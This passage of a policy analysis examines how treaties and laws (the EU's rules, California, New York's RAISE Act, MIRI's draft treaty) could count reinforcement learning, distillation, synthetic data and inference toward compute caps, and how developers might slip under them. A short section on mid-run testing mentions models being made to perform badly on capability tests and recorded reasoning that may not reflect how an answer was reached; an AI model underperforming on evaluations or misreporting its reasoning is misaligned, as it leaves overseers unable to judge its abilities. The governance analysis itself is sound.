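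New York's RAISE Act originally went further on distillation than California's law. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and also models distilled from them. A distilled model could therefore be covered however little compute its own training took. But the original law applied only to developers who had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, so a small company that distilled a frontier model cheaply would not have been covered.

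New York's amended RAISE Act drops the distillation clause and the cost threshold, and its definition of a frontier model follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. No instrument in the table now counts the teacher model's training when a developer distils a model.

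### Earlier American thresholds

California had previously considered a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 would have "covered" models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created another covered model. This fixed amount is 30% of the main threshold, close to the Commission's one third, which is a share of the original model's compute. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

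President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order didn't specify how to count post-training, and *Beyond Training* notes that it didn't address inference either. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

That same month, just before leaving office, the Biden administration had issued a rule restricting the export of weights from closed models above the same threshold. It exempted published weights, which a foreign state could download anyway. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

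### MIRI's two limits

MIRI's 2025 draft has the same 10^24 FLOP ceiling as Miotti's 2023 treaty, but adds a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. Scher and colleagues explain that governments can't realistically stop people from using larger models whose weights are already public, but could stop large modifications to them.

The draft defines post-training to include any training of a model older than the agreement, whatever the method, so a state could not get the higher limit by describing its work as continued pretraining. As worded, the 10^23 limit also applies to the post-training of new models, although Scher and colleagues explain in the notes that they meant it for existing ones. Both limits apply to a training run, and neither the definitions nor the article on training states whether several runs on the same model are counted together.

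Scher and colleagues count operations at 16-bit precision or in the format actually used, whichever gives the higher number. Each 8-bit operation still counts as one, so switching to 8-bit numbers would not lower a developer's total. The European Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

Even below 10^23 FLOP, any run above 10^22 would need approval in advance. The developer would first have to hand over its training code, give inspectors supervised access to its data and estimate the total compute. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only techniques on an approved list, and the treaty's technical body could halt it if the model showed worrying abilities or behaviour.

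Under these conditions, a state could train a student on 600,000 reasoning traces without approval, since that takes about 10^21 FLOP. A repeat of R1-Zero, at an estimated 1 to 3 × 10^22 FLOP, would need approval, as would a month of RL on the scale of INTELLECT-3. Composer 2 would be illegal. Most states would therefore need the consent of two foreign governments to do RL on R1-Zero's scale. MIRI would also allow exemptions for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, and these could include runs above 10^24 FLOP.

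The list of allowed techniques matters especially for RL. MIRI explains that monitored runs could use algorithms from before the agreement, but inspectors would treat a later algorithm as evidence of banned research. For instance, a state could keep using GRPO, but it could not use a much more efficient successor unless the technical body added it to the list.

The treaty's research restrictions would also apply below the monitoring threshold. According to MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, they would cover research on training methods that greatly increase general ability or greatly reduce the compute needed.

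### Why MIRI chose these numbers

MIRI set the 10^24 limit slightly below the compute used for near-frontier open models in August 2025. It expected a treaty to take effect one or two years later and wanted a margin for better algorithms. The monitoring threshold of 10^22 is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless.

MIRI admits that "nobody knows" how much compute a dangerous system would need, and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. That is a reason to set a strict limit, but it doesn't favour 10^24 over, say, 3 × 10^23. MIRI accepts that negotiators might change the numbers. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that also calls for a halt, has a similar treaty with the same training limits, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*.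 It says readers should treat the numbers "only as guesses".

MIRI describes its thresholds as two gambles. One is that nobody could build superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the algorithms and data available before the treaty. The other is that nobody could do it with 10^22 FLOP and secretly improved algorithms. The draft also implies a third gamble, which MIRI doesn't list: that no existing model would become dangerous after another 10^23 FLOP of post-training. This may be the most important gamble for a state under the cap, because the best downloaded model plus 10^23 FLOP of RL could easily be stronger than anything the state could train from scratch with 10^24 FLOP.

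MIRI gives reasons for a separate post-training limit but doesn't explain, in either its notes on the training article or its later post on thresholds, why the limit should be a tenth of the main one. It recognises that the effect of post-training and inference compute on ability is uncertain. Scher and colleagues add that a method which made much better use of fine-tuning or inference would pose "a major risk to the agreement and its verification", possibly with little warning. They saw early signs of such a change in OpenAI's first reasoning models. They think the agreement would probably still work if governments adopted it soon, but might not if governments waited.

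Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would last up to thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. The technical body would also test new models to see whether the limits still made sense. It could lower the 10^23 limit if RL became much more efficient, but it could not undo post-training that states had already completed.

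Scher and colleagues also cite older arms control treaties. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and required its members to scrap dozens of large ones. Both are precedents for a numerical cap, and in the naval treaty states accepted one below what they already had. Unlike scrapped warships, however, open-weight models can still be downloaded. MIRI's cap leaves existing models in use, so it needs a rule for what people do to them afterwards.

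The May 2026 summary keeps the same three thresholds and describes how governments might adopt them in stages. The United States and China would begin by tracking their own chips and sharing limited information. They would then notify each other of major training runs, test ways of verifying limits, and finally sign a binding agreement that other countries could join.

### Pauses on RL in 2026

Two companies have already restricted RL without restricting the rest of their training in the same way. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in RL training meant to prepare its latest models for deployment, and it kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

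These pauses were voluntary and short, and neither company tied its pause to a FLOP threshold. Anthropic chose what to stop based on the kind of task the model was training on. MIRI's inspectors could make a similar choice for runs above 10^22 FLOP, since they would see the code and data before approving them. The EU's and California's thresholds count RL compute the same way whether it trains a model to do school mathematics or to break into computer networks.

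## Ways to count post-training compute, and where each fails

Governments that agree on the size of a cap must still decide which computation counts toward it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists suggested thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP and notes disagreement over whether to include post-training and inference.

In a hypothetical case, a developer downloads a base model that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train and adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP of RL, close to the higher estimate for Cursor's Composer 2. Users of the resulting model then spend 10 million tokens on problems that would normally take 10,000. The table compares the total under six counting rules with the proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP, or with MIRI's limit of 10^23 for the post-training rule.

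| Rule | Total (FLOP) | Result | What it misses | Harmless work it burdens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0 by the new developer | Legal | All of the RL | None |
| The developer's own compute | 2 × 10^25 | 20 times the cap | The base, and additions by several developers in turn | Very little |
| Cumulative compute | 2.6 × 10^25 | 26 times the cap | Inference | Any change to a large public model |
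| Separate post-training limit | 2 × 10^25 | 200 times the limit | Efficient RL, and perhaps repeated runs | Large projects to add a language or field |
| Weighted sum, with RL counted tenfold | 2.1 × 10^26 | 210 times the cap | Changes in what RL achieves per FLOP | RL that adds little ability |
| Cumulative compute plus converted inference | 2.6 × 10^27 | 2,600 times the cap | Better scaffolds | Long answers to harmless questions |

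Five of the six rules would forbid this run. The rules differ more on small runs. If the developer had added only 2 × 10^22 FLOP of RL, about as much as R1-Zero probably received, the own-compute rule and the post-training limit would both allow it. The cumulative and weighted rules would forbid it because the base alone is six times over the cap.

### Counting only some of the training

A cap on pretraining alone leaves a developer that downloads an open-weight model free to do any amount of RL on it. The cap also depends on distinguishing pretraining from fine-tuning, and developers could exploit this by describing much of what they do to a downloaded model as fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that the two use the same basic operations and differ only in the amount of training, the kind of data and the effect.

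Counting only the developer's own compute removes that incentive. But it would let the developer add 9 × 10^23 FLOP of RL to the base model, which is 30 to 90 times what R1-Zero probably used. A second developer could then download the resulting model and add as much again.

### Counting the base as well

Cumulative counting prevents this relay and works reasonably well in a law that only imposes duties, but in a ban it would prohibit far too much. Fine-tuning the base on ten million tokens of hospital notes would take about 2 × 10^18 FLOP if 32 billion parameters were active. That is less than a millionth of the base's compute, but the total would still exceed the cap. The rule would also forbid training meant to make the model safer.

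*Thomson* (2026) describes the kind of project such a ban would stop. Its developers adapt open-weight models to specialist fields by changing the values the models express, training them on private documents and teaching them to use research tools.

Pistillo and Villalobos would exempt small changes. They recommend counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, which would be 9 × 10^23 FLOP for this base. They derive the figure from a 2022 scaling study in which a model's loss varied by about 1% by chance, so a drop of 2% would be a real improvement. If loss falls with compute to the power of 0.15, the extra compute needed is:

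0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144, or 14.4% more

The answer depends heavily on the exponent. With the 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues measured, the same 2% drop would take 50% more compute. More importantly, the calculation treats fine-tuning as extra pretraining. R1-Zero's RL took far less than 15% of its base's pretraining compute, so it would have been exempt, even though it is the best-known example of what a capped state would want to do.

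### A separate limit, and the problem of repeated runs

MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP covers only the compute added to the base model, not the compute used to train it originally. Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below the limit. The hospital project, for example, would use about 0.002% of it. Larger civilian projects could exceed it, however. A country that wanted to train the base model on a trillion tokens in its own language would need about 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

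The draft doesn't say whether several runs on the same model add up. If they don't, a developer could split 2 × 10^25 FLOP of RL into slightly more than 200 legal runs, each starting from the weights the last one produced. Inspectors would know about these runs, because every run above 10^22 FLOP needs approval. Runs just below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, but the same amount of RL would take about 2,000 of them, or 38 years at a week each on an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s. A state could still pass 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks this way, so the limit on hardware slows splitting but doesn't prevent it.

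Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning "in one instance or the aggregate". A treaty could adopt this wording, but someone would then have to track each model's ancestry. If one company uses 9 × 10^22 FLOP to fine-tune a public model and publishes the result, the next company could add only 10^22 FLOP. That company might not know about the earlier fine-tuning, since developers don't always disclose which models they built on, as Cursor's launch of Composer 2 showed.

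Despite this difficulty, a separate limit with aggregation suits downloaded models better than the other training rules do. It allows routine changes to any public model but restricts large changes, whoever makes them.

### Why a fixed weight for RL doesn't work

In their joint post, writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI give a possible reason for counting RL more heavily. Reasoning training has recently improved models more per FLOP than pretraining has, so a plain sum underestimates the capability of a model that received a lot of reasoning training. They don't suggest a weight.

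Any fixed weight would be wrong most of the time, because the returns to RL fall so quickly. Suppose the first 2 × 10^22 FLOP of RL improves the example base as much as ten times more pretraining would. That is within the 5- to 20-fold range that Heim and Koessler cite for post-training enhancements. By Ord's exchange rates, each further thousandfold increase in RL is then worth another tenfold increase in pretraining:

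| Total RL (FLOP) | Pretraining that would do as well (FLOP) | Pretraining replaced by each added FLOP of RL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^22 | 6 × 10^25 | 2,700 |
| 2 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^26 | 27 |
| 2 × 10^28 | 6 × 10^27 | 0.27 |

Ord's rates are disputed and come from a few tests, so the individual numbers are not very reliable. But the right weight would fall a hundredfold at each step even if the starting value were wrong. With a weight of 2,700, an RL run of 4 × 10^20 FLOP would reach the cap. At 5% of peak speed, that run takes about 2,200 H100-hours and costs around $4,400, which a small company could afford.

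### What belongs in the RL total

Suppose the 2 × 10^25 FLOP in the example covers generating the attempts (a quarter of it) and training on them. The total changes with what the rule includes:

| What the rule includes | RL compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training on the attempts | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Also generating those attempts | 2 × 10^25 |
| Also running a reference copy and a scoring model, each as large as the main model | 3 × 10^25 |
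| Also generating and scoring an equal number of attempts that the developer discarded | 4 × 10^25 |

Every total in this table is far above the cap. For a run near a limit, however, the choice of definition could determine whether it is over. A run that counts as 6 × 10^22 FLOP under the narrowest definition counts as 1.6 × 10^23 under the broadest, which is over MIRI's limit.

Compute used for rollouts belongs in the total, since the model can't learn without them. Discarded rollouts are harder to classify. They don't directly change the weights, but removing the useless ones improves the remaining data. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data even if the data is discarded, and the same reasoning applies to rollouts.

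Scoring models can contribute a lot to the results of post-training. According to the joint post, OpenAI researchers gave a "universal verifier" and reward models much of the credit for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Building a reward model may require millions of sample answers. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train such models. One practical reason to leave it out is that a developer may use one scoring model for many later models, and adding its full training compute to each would count the same work many times. That reason doesn't apply to the compute used to run the scorer during RL, which is part of the run itself.

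It is less clear whether failed experiments should count toward a model's total. The *Thomson* developers searched for the best mixture of training data by training and testing many candidates, first on a small model and then on the target model. The mixture they found scored 0.70 on their combined measure, compared with 0.20 for a hand-tuned one. The trial models' weights weren't used in the final model, but their results improved it. Still, counting every trial would penalise careful testing, and staff often can't say which future model an experiment will benefit. A treaty can leave trials out of the final model's total if each trial must itself stay within the limit.

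Synthetic data can change the total far more than any of these. Suppose a state has a model with 32 billion active parameters solve 100,000 problems, using 10 million tokens on each, and then trains the model on a 10,000-token version of each solution:

generating: 100,000 × 10^7 × (6.4 × 10^10) ≈ 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP

training: 100,000 × 10^4 × 6 × (32 × 10^9) ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP

A rule that counted only the training would miss 99.7% of the compute. The EU would count the rest too, but MIRI's draft doesn't specify whether to do so. Even the EU's rule leaves some uncertainty, because developers also use models to write tasks, tools and scoring rubrics, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2, and to grade or filter text that people wrote. According to the joint post, existing rules probably don't cover these uses neatly.

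If another model (the teacher) wrote the solutions, a rule may also need to account for the teacher's own training. Pistillo and Villalobos offer two options. One is to regulate every student whose teacher is above the threshold, which under a 10^24 cap would outlaw any model, however small, that had learned from DeepSeek-V3. The other is to lower the threshold tenfold for students, because they estimate that distillation can reduce the compute needed by up to about ten times. The student in the earlier example, trained on 600,000 reasoning traces, would still use only about 1% of the lower limit. The tenfold estimate is also rough, since in one case they cite, a student used 50 times less compute.

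Pistillo and Villalobos would make a similar adjustment for model expansion, in which a developer adds new parameters to a trained model and continues training. In the studies they collected, expansion saved 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. MIRI's draft already covers the expansion of models older than the treaty, because it counts any training of those models as post-training.

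### Adding inference

Pistillo and Villalobos also propose converting heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training compute. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference than normal usually substitutes for about a 100-fold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, they think using 100,000 to a million times more could substitute for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase. Regulators would multiply a model's training compute by the corresponding factor.

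Their worked example takes a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and raises its inference per request from 10^11 to 10^15 FLOP, which they call three orders of magnitude when it is four. The baseline is a more serious problem. A model of that size uses about 10^11 FLOP on a single token, so an ordinary 10,000-token answer would already be thousands of times above the baseline. Applied literally, the rule would multiply the training compute of almost every reasoning model by 100. The table at the start of this section instead uses 10,000 tokens as the baseline.

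Even with a sensible baseline, a model's legal status would depend on what its users did. Ord objects that thresholds are meant to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". For a downloaded model, no one can predict how much inference the heaviest user will run. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that enforcement would be difficult because hundreds of models are large enough to reach the threshold with enough inference.

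Another approach is to add up everything a model uses over its lifetime:

total = pretraining + post-training + deployment

Ord uses this sum to compare costs. He doesn't propose it as a legal limit, and it would work poorly as one. In the example, deployment would use more compute than training after about 40 billion answers of 10,000 tokens each, which a fleet of 100,000 H100s could produce in two months at 5% utilisation. A popular translation service could therefore exceed the cap, while a laboratory using the same model on one dangerous problem would add almost nothing to the total.

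Ord suggests keeping an ordinary threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, and adding a lower one, such as 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from a lot of inference. This rule depends on the model rather than its use, and it would cover the example. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord warns that it adds complexity and makes the boundary less clear. It would also cover many models, since developers now give most large ones some reasoning training. A treaty with a 10^24 cap and the same hundredfold gap would set the lower threshold at 10^22, which is already MIRI's threshold for monitoring.

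### The reply to Ord

How much any such rule is needed depends on how far inference can raise a small model. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, used public benchmark results to test Ord's case of a small model given 10,000 times more inference, during a fellowship with MIRI's governance team. (The conclusions are not necessarily MIRI's.)

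Returns diminished in every period. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given token budget, so the best results needed both more training compute and more tokens. In one comparison, the less-trained models used 1.6 million tokens to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, while models with about ten times more training compute used 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, although these two token counts give about 1.2.

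A rate of 1.4 is the inverse of Ord's 0.7 (1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.4), so Ord and Ruiloba Portilla agree on the exchange rate but differ on how far it holds. Ruiloba Portilla finds that scores level off well before a 10,000-fold increase could have its full effect, and that larger models often gain more from extra tokens on hard tasks. On a test of scientific programming, for example, gpt-oss-120b gained five times as much per additional token as the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

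This is a good reason to doubt Ord's most extreme case, but the data are limited and mostly from science and mathematics tests. They also leave out repeated sampling with a checker, the method gpt-oss-120b used to reach a gold-medal score in programming. Newer models also keep improving up to larger token budgets than older ones did. Ord has since softened his position, and now says the shift to inference is no reason to abandon thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still use a lot of training compute.

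Ruiloba Portilla finds Ord's other argument harder to answer. A developer can use a lot of inference compute to produce better answers, train the model to give those answers directly, and repeat the process with the improved model. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero. After every 25,000 games, it trained the network to predict the moves that the network and a search program had chosen together. The final network played at a professional level even without the search. No one has publicly shown the same success with language models, and Ord thinks the process might stall early. But the cost of generating the answers is falling quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that running one set of benchmarks at a given level of ability becomes about 73 times cheaper each year, though other ways of averaging the same data give figures from 27 to 32,000.

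The rule on synthetic data would largely determine how many rounds a capped state could run. If the compute used to generate the data counts, one round of the 100,000-problem example comes to about 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and MIRI's post-training limit would allow only one round. If only the training counts, the limit would allow about 500 rounds.

### Objections to counting post-training at all

One objection is that RL compute is too weak a measure of ability. R1-Zero improved enormously with very little RL, and some changes need no training compute. *Thomson*'s developers changed a model's values without training, by finding the direction in its internal activity that separated value-laden answers from neutral ones and removing it from the weights. According to the joint post, the effects of different kinds of training also depend on each other in ways researchers don't yet understand.

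But leaving RL out gives it a weight of zero, which the evidence contradicts even more clearly. The joint post defends compute measures because auditors can check them after training and compare them between organisations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that these measures let governments act early, but recommends that regulators be able to revise the limits quickly. These arguments support a rule that triggers an inspection better than they support a ban, because a mistaken inspection does much less harm than a mistaken ban.

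Verifying a count of rollouts is harder, because an inspector has to know whether a model is answering customers or producing training data, and the computation looks nearly the same. Checking what happens to the text could expose private conversations, and *Beyond Training* warns that monitoring individual queries intrudes on privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not. It reviews 20 methods for governing inference and rates none as adequate against a technically capable state that runs the model itself. Governments would have almost no verification to build on, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that existing regimes rely on figures that developers report themselves.

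Inspectors could avoid reading most of the text by measuring only the compute used to update the weights and adding a third for generation. This estimate would be far too low for a developer that discarded most of its attempts. Inspectors might also look for new weights arriving at the chips that generate text, but they would see the same thing at a company that updates its product as often as Cursor does.

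Critics also worry about the burden on ordinary developers. Pistillo and Villalobos note that at the end of 2024, the public site Hugging Face hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. Most fine-tuning uses so little compute that reporting every version would create a huge amount of work and reveal little. This argument is strong against cumulative counting with no minimum, but weak against a rule that starts at 10^22 FLOP, about 5,000 times the hospital project's compute.

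### Testing models instead

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) expects regulators to face more developers using more varied methods, and would put more weight on transparency and on keeping track of data, inference and new algorithms. Capability tests could cover all these methods, because they measure what a model can do, however the developer achieved it.

Such tests have to account for the compute a model uses at inference. *The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi) recommends that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can select, test for dangerous abilities at that budget, and keep records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. The declaration works when a company runs the model on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish advice, which a state can ignore. The recorded reasoning may also differ from what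 led to the answer.

Testing only after training has finished would be risky, so regulators could also test during the run. In the example, a test after every 10^24 FLOP of RL would mean 20 tests, and inspectors could stop the training if a result worried them. A developer that wanted to continue would have a reason to make the model do badly on the tests, so inspectors would need to run them themselves and work hard to get the model's best performance. Testing during the run would usefully supplement a post-training limit, especially for efficient RL that stays below it.

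### Regulating organisations

The joint post also suggests regulating the organisation instead of each model. A company with enough chips or spending would then have duties covering all its AI work, and nobody would need to decide whether a failed experiment or a scoring model belonged to a particular run. According to Ord, another advantage is that such rules could cover powerful models that a company keeps for internal use.

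Someone still has to decide which organisations to include. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that any threshold draws a sharp line across risks that mostly vary continuously. An organisation that distils a frontier model cheaply might fall below the threshold. The approach also suits domestic law better than a treaty. A government can supervise its companies, but under a training cap the government may itself be the developer, and only other states could check its compliance.

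### Limiting the chips

Limits on hardware would restrict RL, synthetic data and inference without anyone having to tell them apart. At 5% of peak speed, the 2 × 10^25 FLOP of RL in the example would occupy about 12,700 H100s for a year. A state with fewer chips would have to take longer or do less RL.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how well governments could enforce such limits. They think governments could still track new chips and supervise known sites even at low thresholds, because only a few companies make the chips and inspectors can cut a site's power as a last resort. Finding hidden chips is much harder. Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners.

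If the example run took two years instead of one, it would need about 6,300 H100s and could be too small for satellites to detect. A run at MIRI's post-training limit would need only about 63 H100s for a year. Developers can also spread training, especially RL, over several sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) therefore recommends registering clusters above a threshold for computing speed or memory, tracking chips, investigating finances and protecting whistleblowers.

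A limit strict enough to prevent a 10^23 FLOP run would also prevent far more useful computing than a limit on training alone. The same 63 chips could run more than a thousand agents at 5% utilisation, enough for a hospital group or a small ministry. MIRI's draft reduces this loss by letting owners keep using existing models on larger clusters in monitored sites.
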